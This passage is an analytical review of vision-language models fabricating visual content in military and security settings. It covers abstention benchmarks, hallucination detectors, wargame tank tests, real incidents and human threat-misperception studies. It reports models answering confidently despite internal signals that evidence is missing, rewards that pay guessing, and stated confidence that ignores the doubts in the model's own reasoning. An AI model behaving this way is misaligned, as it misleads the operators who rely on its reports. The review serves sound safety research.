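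The newest models in this study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and there is little evidence on later commercial models. Some new versions had higher mirage rates than the ones they replaced. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) reports rates of 45% to 88% for ten base models tested with blank and wrong images.

### Mirages when an image is present

In normal use the model has an image but may still answer without relying on it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for this in two open models. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, wrote that it could not answer. Then they reworded questions slightly until the same picture produced one answer of each kind, and trained linear probes on the model's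 internal values to tell the two kinds apart.

On individual benchmarks, probes that read one answer at a time were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that compared the two answers in a pair reached 71% to 97%, but an analyst with a single report has no second answer to compare. The labels are also only a proxy, because a model that uses an image of a normal chest may give the same answer it would have given without the image, and this method would label that answer mirage-like.

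Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In a textual-bias mirage, the model works out an answer from the question and ignores the picture. In a spurious-image mirage, it internally represents visual content that does not exist and answers from that. The probes worked best on short radiology questions, which contain few clues to the answer, and the researchers take this as a sign of spurious-image mirages. If they are right, removing clues from questions would help only with textual-bias mirages. They present this as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work.

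### Registering that evidence is missing, and answering anyway

A closed van is a simple case of missing evidence, and the right answer to "What is in the van?" is "I cannot tell". *TRAPSBench*, released in August 2026, tests whether models give such answers. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built 1,404 pairs of cases from simulated videos of moving objects. One case in each pair has an answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself makes no sense. The main score is

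PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstentions − false abstentions)

where accuracy and false abstentions come from the answerable cases and correct abstentions from the unanswerable ones. A model that is right 70% of the time, abstains on 30% of the unanswerable cases and wrongly abstains on 2% of the others would score 0.7 × 0.28, or about 0.20. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never does.

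The best of sixteen models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 with ordinary prompts. The researchers then told the models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Correct abstentions, ordinary prompt | Correct abstentions, told to abstain | False abstentions, ordinary prompt | False abstentions, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
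| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt made a large difference in the commercial models with little downside, but the trade-off was much less favorable in the two small open models. Models also detected nonsensical questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence, so an operator who has seen a model reject an absurd question can't assume that it will also abstain when asked what is inside a closed van. In a sample of six models' failures to abstain, 87% to 99% involved visual observations that the video did not contain.

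Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal values to test whether those values reflect the missing evidence. Probes trained on one type of case and tested on another separated answerable from unanswerable cases with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.91. The results hardly changed when the researchers used only cases in which the model had confidently made something up. Some probes trained on hidden outcomes also worked on nonsensical questions about fully visible videos, which suggests that they weren't simply detecting a wall that hid the outcome. The researchers chose the best layer for each test after seeing the results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

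They also added the model's internal pattern for "unanswerable" to its activations while it wrote. This raised abstentions on answerable videos from 11% to as much as 60% when the prompt mentioned abstention, but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes, but the ordinary prompt seems to block its effect. Two other open models showed a similar internal signal, though the blocking was weaker in one and absent in the other.

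### How scoring can reward a guess

Why would a model answer when its own internal values indicate that it cannot know? One explanation is that its training made guessing pay. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I cannot tell". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

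p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. The POPE benchmark accepts only "yes" or "no" and gives no credit for abstaining. A common form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, has the same flaw because it gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining.

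Developers can also score the stated confidence. One reward that Xiao and colleagues tested is

R = a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 60%, claiming 100% earns 0.20 on average and claiming 60% earns 0.36, so honesty pays. It still does not teach abstention. An honest guess earns p² on average, which is never below zero, and the model would learn to keep answering with a low number attached.

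This kind of training reduces overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of mathematical problems and recorded Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence. It averaged 70% in the original model, 53% after training with the reward above, and 22% after training with their own method, which also scores the model's confidence in what it sees. Across the thirteen benchmarks, the ECE fell from 0.421 in the original model to 0.167 with the reward above and 0.098 with their method.

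This evidence for the explanation is indirect, because showing that a different reward can reduce overconfidence does not prove that the original reward created it. Pramono and colleagues call reward design only "a candidate mechanism", based on a difference between model families. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more, but it often made Qwen3-VL abstain less, even though 24% of Qwen3-VL's sampled reasoning texts expressed doubt that the final answer left out. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model, changing only the penalty for a wrong guess.

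Even when a model is better calibrated, its stated confidence can depend little on its written reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the image description in Qwen3-VL-4B's reasoning with a substantially different one. The stated confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases, and in 82% to 90% of cases for the version that Xiao and colleagues had trained. Some stability is reasonable, because the model still had the image. But confidence did not consistently fall even after the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck", so an officer can't assume that a stated "9 out of 10" reflects the doubts a few lines above it.

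A more direct approach is to train models on cases where they should decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. This cut mirage rates from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer described blank images, but they also declined to answer some questions about valid ones. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind. In target identification, such an image could be a drone frame of the next village, or of the same road a day earlier.

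### Reading the warning signs directly

If the model's internal values contain signs of fabrication that its answer omits, software might be able to detect them. Three kinds of detector try to do this at different moments.

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, trained a small classifier to predict whether a model's answer would contain a hallucination, using the model's internal state after it has processed the image and question but before it writes anything. Across eight open models, the classifier's AUROC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.69 for one that used only the vision encoder's output. It was 0.878 for questions about objects, 0.804 for attributes and 0.708 for relationships. The check cannot identify which word will be wrong, but it takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds, so a system could decline a risky question or pass it to a person before the model writes a false report.

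The Prelim Attention Score (PAS), developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is computed while the model writes. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, add up the weight that goes to the words the model has already written. When that share is high, the model is probably relying on its own text rather than the image. The score needs no training, and its AUROC averaged 0.85 for three older models describing everyday photographs. Part of this performance may come from position, because later words have more text before them to attend to and hallucinations also tend to come late. The score would also be of little use for a one-word "yes", which has no words before it. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, measure how widely attention scatters over unrelated regions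 of the image, on the theory that a real object concentrates it in one place.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CADMP, a method that combines attention with a masking check. CADMP measures how abruptly attention to the image shifts between layers of the network, then greys out the 30% of the image that received the most attention just before the largest shift. If the probability of "rifle" drops sharply, the word depended on that region, but if it hardly changes, the word probably came from something other than that region.

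The masking check was weak on its own. It tests whether a word depends on the image, not whether the word is right. If a model mistakes a shovel for a rifle, hiding the shovel should lower the probability of "rifle", so the false report would pass the check.

An AUROC does not directly give error rates, so the last column below estimates them by assuming, as in signal detection theory, that the scores for true and false reports form bell curves of equal width. Because the tests used different models and images, small differences between rows mean little.

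| Detector | Test | AUROC | True reports flagged when it catches 90% of false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALP | Questions about objects | 0.878 | 36% |
| CADMP | Captions of everyday photographs | 0.857 | 41% |
| PAS | Descriptions of everyday photographs | 0.850 | 43% |
| Uncertainty of the model's word probabilities | Same captions as CADMP | 0.668 | 75% |
| Masking check alone | Same captions as CADMP | 0.656 | 76% |

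At the 7.9% error rate on HALP's object questions, about 80 of 1,000 reports would be false. A detector performing at HALP's level that caught 72 of them would also flag about 330 true reports. More than four in five warnings would be mistaken, and a busy analyst might start to ignore them.

Accuracy can overstate how well a detector works. CADMP classified 87.6% of the objects in Qwen2.5-VL's captions correctly, but all six methods it was compared with scored about 87%, even those with a poor AUROC. Probably about 87% of the objects were real, so a detector that accepted every object as real would have done almost as well.

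Word probabilities are a weak sign of hallucination in captions but a more useful one in answers to direct questions. On POPE, a simple measure of their uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83 in the same study, about the same as CADMP. An operator whose system exposes these probabilities could therefore get some evidence of whether the supposed rifle is there by asking a yes/no question about it.

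### Beyond everyday photographs

Wen and colleagues trained CADMP on one collection of images and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 4 to 14 points lower than when it was trained and tested on the same collection. When it was trained on Pascal VOC and tested on POPE, its AUROC was about 0.75 on all three models. By the same estimate as before, catching 90% of false reports would then mean flagging about 63% of true ones. Both collections consist of ordinary photographs, and switching to thermal or drone images is a much bigger change.

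HALP's classifiers were trained and tested on questions from the same pool of benchmarks, so its results do not show how well they would work on other data. Even within that pool, its AUROC on questions about time and video was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, and drone surveillance consists largely of video. PAS has no trained classifier, but someone still has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm, and the right cutoff may differ for imagery in which every object is small. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?*, PAS could eventually support reliability checks in remote sensing, but the published tests used COCO and Pascal VOC.

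I would not trust any of these detectors on military imagery until someone had tested it on images from the same sensor, including many without targets, and published both kinds of error. All three also need internal values that the makers of commercial models do not normally provide. Asadi and colleagues suggest a check that needs only the finished text, which is to ask the question again without the image and compare the answers. If the model reports a rifle both times, its first report is weak evidence that the image contains one, though the rifle may still be there.

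## Tests on weapons, vehicles and military scenes

Most of the error rates so far come from photographs of kitchens, pets and streets. Direct evidence on military scenes is limited, and little of it measures fabrication. Measuring fabrication requires scenes that contain nothing resembling the target, because a model that labels a truck as a tank has only misclassified the truck.

### Tanks and trucks in a video game

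In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used small VLMs to check the output of an object detector. They recorded 55 ten-second clips from a small drone's viewpoint in multiplayer matches of the video game Battlefield 6. Twenty clips show destroyed armoured vehicles, ten show working tanks and ten show working infantry fighting vehicles, which are lighter and carry troops. The other fifteen show trucks, excavators and light armoured vehicles that detectors often mistake for tanks.

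The detector, Grounding DINO, detects objects that match a typed prompt, in this case "military tank". From each clip, the software took the frame with the detector's highest confidence score and passed it to one of four open VLMs, all small enough to run on a laptop. Depending on the clip, the VLM classified the vehicle as a tank or not a tank, as working or destroyed, or as a tank or an infantry fighting vehicle.

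| Model | Rejects a false "tank" (15 clips) | Working or destroyed (40 clips) | Tank or infantry fighting vehicle (20 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.3% | 70% | 70% |

The prompt for the first column began with a false claim, "A zero shot object detector has identified a military tank in this image". Both Qwen models rejected it all 15 times, which is encouraging because similar claims misled many models in other tests. But this part of the test contained no real tanks, so a model that rejected every claim would also have scored 100%. With only 15 clips, a model that wrongly confirmed 18% of such vehicles would also still have about a one in twenty chance of getting them all right.

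Each of the 15 clips contained a vehicle, and the researchers chose only clips in which the detector had found something. The errors in the first column are therefore misclassifications, and the test does not show what the models would report about an empty field.

The question about damage comes closer to testing attribute hallucination. Gemma3-12B recognised all 20 wrecks, but it also described 12 of the 20 working vehicles as destroyed, and Gemma3-4B did the same with 17. On a battlefield, this error could leave troops facing a tank they believed was out of action. Calling a wreck a working vehicle would waste a weapon and endanger anyone near the wreck. Gemma3-4B made this mistake with 4 of the 20 wrecks, and the two Qwen models made it with 1 and 2.

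The models scored between 55% and 90% at telling tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma3-4B got 11 of the 20 clips right, and the two Qwen models' scores differed by one clip.

The researchers also built five scenarios, each with a working tank, a truck and a destroyed tank. A VLM described the objects, and a fresh session that received only the descriptions chose which one to attack. The Qwen models chose the working tank every time. Gemma3-12B chose it in one scenario when it used its own descriptions and in all five when it used Qwen's. Gemma3-4B chose wrongly in all five even with Qwen's accurate descriptions, and in one it justified its choice by citing an "overturned M1A2 Abrams" that no description mentioned. It invented that tank when it had only the descriptions to work from, so checking them against the images would not have caught the error.

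The instructions described all three objects as hostile, and the model could answer only A, B or C. A perfect score therefore does not show that a model would hold fire if there were nothing to attack.

The researchers chose a game because it offers realistic light, smoke and damage, and burning armoured vehicles are hard to stage. This is a reasonable way to compare models. But game designers draw vehicles that players can recognise quickly, and the clips lack the thermal blur and radio interference of many real drone feeds. The models may also have seen pictures from similar games in training. There is therefore no good reason to expect the same error rates on real video. All the questions were about vehicles, so the results are little help in predicting how a model would identify a shovel in a man's hands.

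### Earlier target recognition systems

Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models that had no special training on the targets. A detector cropped everything it classified as a vehicle, and the model then named the object in each crop. The images came from DSIAC, a military collection of 2,595 images showing eight classes of vehicle at 1,000 to 5,000 metres; a collection of ordinary and thermal driving images; and a set of 200 synthetic desert scenes.

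The models were much less accurate at long distances. GPT-4o, choosing from a list of labels after step-by-step reasoning, correctly named 73.6% of the DSIAC vehicles at 1,000 metres and 73.5% at 2,000 metres, but only 36.4% at 3,000 to 5,000 metres. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 73.7% at the shortest distance to 32.8% at the longest. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

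The study's exact figures deserve little weight until someone reproduces them. When the models could answer freely, the researchers matched the most common answer for each class of vehicle to that class, so a model that consistently called a troop carrier a tank might have received credit for it. The free-answer scores are also strangely uniform. All 13 models scored between 5.97 and 6.05 percentage points higher on the desert scenes than on the driving images, and simulated rain lowered all 13 scores by between 2.96 and 3.03 points. Models whose accuracy on the desert scenes ranges from 11% to 64% would normally gain and lose different amounts when the images change.

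The study reports no false alarm rate for images without targets. Its open-ended prompt, "Name the specific vehicle", implies that a vehicle is present, and its list of labels includes "novel" for an unfamiliar object but nothing for an empty crop. Ranasinghe and colleagues argue that a VLM can remove a detector's false positives, but support this with only one example image.

One error in the study is hard to classify. In heavy simulated rain, GPT-4o called a tank a boat and cited "the surrounding water" as a reason. The label is a misclassification, because the tank was in the image. The water may be an object hallucination, since the images simulate a desert, but the rain had degraded the picture so badly that part of it may have looked like water.

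*An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI, describes a different kind of system. It finds and labels objects but does not describe scenes in sentences. A user without technical training defines the target shortly before the system runs, with a few words, a few example images or both. The software then searches aerial video, matches its detections across overlapping frames, adjusts their scores and draws a heat map of likely targets. Its first application was finding unexploded ordnance on airfield runways. The abstract gives no error rates and does not mention target-free images, although a runway survey would produce many, since most of a runway has no ordnance on it.

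The only false alarm figures from these three projects therefore come from the 15 video game clips, which involve lookalikes rather than empty ground. The projects cover vehicles and ordnance, but not firearms held by people or counts of people. Some evidence on firearms comes from a detector that schools already use.

### Three real incidents

None of the public accounts of the following incidents shows that a VLM hallucinated, though people may cite the incidents as examples of AI hallucinating a threat.

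| Incident | System | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Police detain students at a Maryland school, October 2025 | Omnilert Gun Detect, a gun detector | Misclassification |
| US forces prepare to board a Chinese ship, spring 2026 | An AI chatbot that the reports do not name | False conclusion about the cargo |
| Missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Not established for this strike | Outdated information, according to press reports |

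In the Maryland case, on 20 October 2025, 16-year-old student Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert software monitoring the school's cameras flagged a possible gun. The company's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes a system that finds a human body, searches for a firearm close to it and tracks both from frame to frame. Omnilert also writes that visual gun detection relies on convolutional neural networks, which many object detectors use. Neither description mentions a VLM, though they do not specify which version the school was running.

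Many headlines said the software had mistaken the crisp packet for a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, quoted by the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, gave a slightly different explanation: the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. In both explanations, the camera recorded a real object and the software mislabelled it, so this was a misclassification.

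The students have since sued Omnilert, the county and several officials. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that they allege the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. If the allegation is true, this is another wrong answer given with high confidence.

Police came only after the principal reported an alert that had already been cancelled. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff and a police representative had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The principal had paused the video and enlarged the image, and the inspector general noted that doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. According to the students'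 account, summarised in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched four boys.

The inspector general also reported figures from the system's ordinary use. Omnilert's monitoring operation filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district's schools over two years, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures describe the same stream of flags, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required notifying the police. Matthews points out that some of the rest were not detection errors, because they involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. These figures are not enough to calculate a false alarm rate, which also requires the number of harmless scenes that the software correctly ignored.

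A lawsuit alleges that the same product missed a gun before a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025. No court has confirmed the allegation.

The Chinese ship case involved text rather than cameras, as far as is publicly known. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to CNN's account, as summarized in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence. Aircraft were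 in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The accounts differ on what the chatbot got wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a hallucination in which the chatbot made up its conclusion. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the chatbot misidentified the material on board, which is the same kind of error as confusing a shovel with a rifle. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry.

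Afterwards the analyst also had AI write up the chatbot's conclusion in the usual layout of such reports. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A VLM's fluent sentence about a rifle could mislead in the same way. According to the Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors and warned that the military has no shared guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

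The strike on Minab was by far the deadliest of the three. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

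Press reports that cite US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), attribute the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The US military used Maven heavily in the opening strikes, but Palantir, which makes its software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). AI may have contributed to the choice of target, but old information would be enough to explain the error. Even a model that described a 2013 image perfectly would have placed the school inside the base.

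### When weapons are rare

The school figures fit the pattern in the earlier crowd of 1,000 people, where most weapon reports were false because few people were armed. Suppose weapons are rarer still, and a system with a 95% hit rate and a 4% false alarm rate examines 10,000 scenes, of which 1% contain a weapon.

| | Scenes | Reports of a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| With a weapon | 100 | 95 |
| Without a weapon | 9,900 | 396 |
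| Total | 10,000 | 491 |

Only 95 of the 491 reports are true, or 19%. The general formula is

share of reports that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of scenes with a weapon, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The result depends heavily on p, which is a property of the place and not of the model. If 10% of the scenes contained a weapon, 73% of the reports would be right. If only 0.1% did, the figure would be about 2%. In a test where half the images contain weapons, it would be 96%.

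In the example, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct reports only from 19% to 20%. Halving the false alarm rate to 2% instead would raise it to 32%. The false alarm rate is therefore the more important number to measure for a system that searches mostly empty scenes, but the military studies mostly omit it.

### Adding a second check

A second system could check the 491 reported scenes before anyone acts on them. If it had the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the first, and its errors were independent of the first system's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true reports (95 × 0.95) and about 16 of the 396 false ones (396 × 0.04). About 85% of the confirmed reports would be right, but the two systems together would miss about ten weapons instead of five.

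The result depends on the two systems making independent errors. Suppose instead that the second system repeats a share q of the first system's false reports. The table shows the effect, assuming the second system still confirms 95% of the true reports unless it repeats every answer.

| Second check | True reports left | False reports left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 396 | 19% |
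| Independent errors (q = 0.04) | 90 | 16 | 85% |
| Repeats a quarter of the false reports | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Repeats half of the false reports | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Repeats every answer | 95 | 396 | 19% |

A second system that repeats every answer the first one gives adds no information, but its agreement could make an officer more confident. A report that passes the second check is more likely true than false only if that check rejects more than three quarters of the first system's false reports.

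Different VLMs share some errors, at least on everyday objects. In the missing-part test by Luo and colleagues, all nine models failed on the same 73 of the 452 edited images. No model was wrong on more than about 60% of the images, so independent errors would have produced fewer than five images that all nine got wrong. The models probably failed together partly because some images were harder than others, but hard images are where a second check would be most useful.

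The false positive test in the video game study measures something close to q, because the VLMs were checking a detector's mistakes. Gemma3-4B repeated 3 of the 15 mistakes, and a q of 0.2 would make 53% of the reports in the example correct. The Qwen models repeated none, but with only 15 clips, q could still be 0.18, which would make 56% of the reports correct. Both percentages assume that the VLM also confirms 95% of the real weapons, which the study did not test with real tanks.

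A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as another camera angle or a later image, than if the same model examines the same frame again. People can also do the second check, but the military may not have enough of them. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades.

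At Kenwood High School, people checked the alert twice before the principal saw it. Omnilert's staff looked at the flagged image and passed it on, repeating the software's error. The district's safety staff then found no threat and cleared the alert within two minutes. The principal didn't notice the cancellation and acted on the original alert, and armed police arrived 17 minutes after the district had cleared it.

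## How people misperceive targets under stress

At Kenwood High School, people failed to stop an error that began with software, but people also report weapons that are not there without software. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) recounts the killing of Amadou Diallo in the Bronx in February 1999. Four plain-clothes police officers ordered Diallo, who was standing in the doorway of his building, not to move. He reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots, killing him. Diallo was unarmed and had apparently been reaching for his wallet.

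### Three failures behind one wrong shot

It is natural to say that the officers "misperceived" the wallet, but that word covers three different failures.

| Failure | What happens | Sign in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing wrongly | The wallet looks like a gun | Sensitivity (d') falls |
| Deciding on too little evidence | The object is unclear, and the officer treats it as a gun | The criterion (c) falls and d' stays the same |
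| Failing to stop a prepared response | The officer sees a wallet, but the finger is already moving | Wrong shots come unusually fast, and the person recognises the mistake at once |

Changes in d' and c do not conclusively show which failure occurred. If fear made every object look slightly more like a gun, armed and unarmed people would both seem more dangerous by the same amount, so d' would not change and c would fall, as if the officer had become more willing to shoot. A shot that the officer could not hold back also counts as an ordinary false alarm. Separating the three failures therefore requires extra evidence, such as response times, eye movements or a second answer without a deadline.

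### Tools taken for guns

Keith Payne's *Prejudice and Perception* (2001) is the starting point for most of this research. Payne showed students the face of a Black or a white man, then a gun or a hand tool, each for a fifth of a second, and asked them to identify the object. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. The face was unrelated to the object, and the experiment involved nothing frightening.

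Payne separated two influences on the answers. Control, C, is the chance that a person answers from the object itself. When control fails, the person falls back on a habitual answer, and A is the chance that this answer is "gun". Using the hit rate H and false alarm rate F,

H = C + A(1 − C)

F = A(1 − C)

so C = H − F and A = F / (1 − C). Suppose that students have H = 0.80 and F = 0.30 after a Black face, and 0.74 and 0.24 after a white one. C is 0.50 both times, but A is 0.60 after the Black face and 0.48 after the white one. The students in this invented example tell guns from tools equally well either way, and only their fallback answer differs.

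Payne and two colleagues found this pattern in *Best laid plans* (2002). Race affected only the fallback answer, and hurrying people reduced their control. The formula shows why haste increases the effect of race even if the stereotype stays the same. If C in the example drops from 0.50 to 0.20, the false alarm rates become 48% and 38%, so the gap grows from 6 points to almost 10.

Other researchers have reliably replicated the basic effect, according to a dissertation by Laukenmann, but they still disagree about the mental processes behind it.

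### Shooting at pictures

Correll and colleagues replaced the naming task with a decision about whether to shoot. In their video game, a man appeared in a street, park or station, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and students pressed "shoot" or "don't shoot". The first study gave 40 students 850 milliseconds to respond. The second analysed data from 39 students, who had 630 milliseconds and won or lost money with each answer.

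| | 850 milliseconds | 630 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed Black men shot | 7% | 16% |
| Unarmed white men shot | 6% | 12% |
| Armed Black men not shot | 2% | 7% |
| Armed white men not shot | 4% | 12% |
| d', Black / white targets | 3.30 / 3.28 | 2.48 / 2.47 |
| c, Black / white targets | −0.17 / −0.09 | −0.24 / +0.03 |

The target's race changed the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′). The shorter deadline cut d′ by about 0.8, while c, averaged over Black and white targets, stayed near −0.1. The two studies also differed in their penalties and participants, so the comparison is rough. The results for the shorter deadline exclude six pictures that misled many players, such as one in which a stripe on a man's shorts could be mistaken for a gun. With those pictures included, the difference between unarmed Black and white men was no longer statistically significant.

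A low criterion is not always a mistake. The best cutoff depends on how common targets are and what each error costs:

c_best = (1/d') × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (k_F/k_M)]

Here p is the share of people who are armed, k_F is the penalty for shooting an unarmed person rather than holding fire, and k_M is the penalty for failing to shoot an armed one. In the game, half the men were armed, k_F was 25 points (a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 5), and k_M was 50. With a d' of 2.48, the best criterion was −0.28 for both Black and white targets. The students came close to it for Black targets but were more cautious about shooting white ones than the scoring justified. Their error was to use different criteria for the two groups, because race did not predict who was armed.

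In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues had police officers and civilians play a similar game with an 850-millisecond deadline. The object in the man's hand took up about 0.2% of the visual field.

| | Officers from 14 states | Denver officers | Denver civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 113 | 124 | 127 |
| d', Black / white targets | 3.42 / 3.43 | 3.54 / 3.50 | 3.12 / 3.24 |
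| c, Black / white targets | +0.01 / +0.01 | −0.03 / +0.01 | −0.09 / −0.03 |
| Extra time to clear an unarmed Black man | 13 ms | 16 ms | 14 ms |

Officers detected weapons better than civilians and set a nearly neutral criterion. But they took as much extra time as civilians to decide correctly that an unarmed Black man was unarmed. The expectation still slowed them down, and they seem to have overruled it before pressing the button. Among the officers from 14 states, those who served in larger cities or areas with more violent crime showed a greater bias in speed. The difference in criterion is less certain, because an overall test did not show that race affected the criterion differently in the three groups.

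James, James and Vila (2016) object in *The Reverse Racism Effect* that pressing buttons in response to pictures reveals little about how officers act in the field. In their far more realistic simulations, officers were more hesitant to shoot Black suspects than white ones. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, a more recent button-press study of about 440 police officers and civilians, again found bias in both speed and errors, this time between Arab and white targets. The effect of race appears repeatedly in the computer task, but its size and even its direction may differ in the field.

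### Officers who could be hit

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, put people under more realistic stress than experiments in which students might lose a few cents. Thirty-six Dutch police officers faced life-size video suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. In one condition, a cannon shot small plastic bullets at the officers when a suspect had a gun. In the other, the cannon was switched off, and the officers knew that.

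According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter article about the experiment, each officer completed 48 trials per condition and took five to seven hits during the session. Heart rates and reported anxiety rose when the cannon was on. The share of surrendering suspects the officers shot rose from about 12% to about 18%.

The researchers concluded that anxiety biased officers towards shooting, but the false alarm rate alone would not establish this. If the hit rate had been 95% in both conditions, for example, the criterion (c) would have fallen from about −0.2 to −0.4, and sensitivity (d') would also have fallen, from 2.8 to 2.6.

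Whether the cannon was on or off, officers fired at surrendering suspects about 100 milliseconds sooner than at armed ones, so they were probably not waiting to see a gun. Many said afterwards that when the cannon was on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot. Eye tracking of 20 officers showed that anxiety hardly changed where they looked. These results suggest that officers decided on too little evidence, or failed to stop a prepared response, more than that they misperceived what they saw. The experiment cannot fully separate the first two explanations, because an officer who fires before the hands come into view may have decided early or just reacted.

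Other threats do not have the same effect. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, 52 people looked for a target, sometimes under threat of electric shock. The threat raised sensitivity (d') slightly, from 1.55 to 1.66, and did not measurably change the decision criterion (c). The frequency of targets had a much larger effect on c, which was about 0.5 when targets were rare and 0.2 when they were frequent. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, a more recent study of people judging whether an action was aggressive, found that the threat of shock changed neither measure, but that a bystander's frightened face made participants more inclined to report aggression.

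So fear does not simply make people see worse or report more danger. The results may differ because the cannon made armed suspects painful to face, which gave officers a reason to fire early, while a shock unrelated to the picture gives no such reason. The cannon was milder than a real gunfight, and the officers were less anxious by temperament than the general population, so the experiment may understate fear's effect on soldiers.

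### Anger without danger

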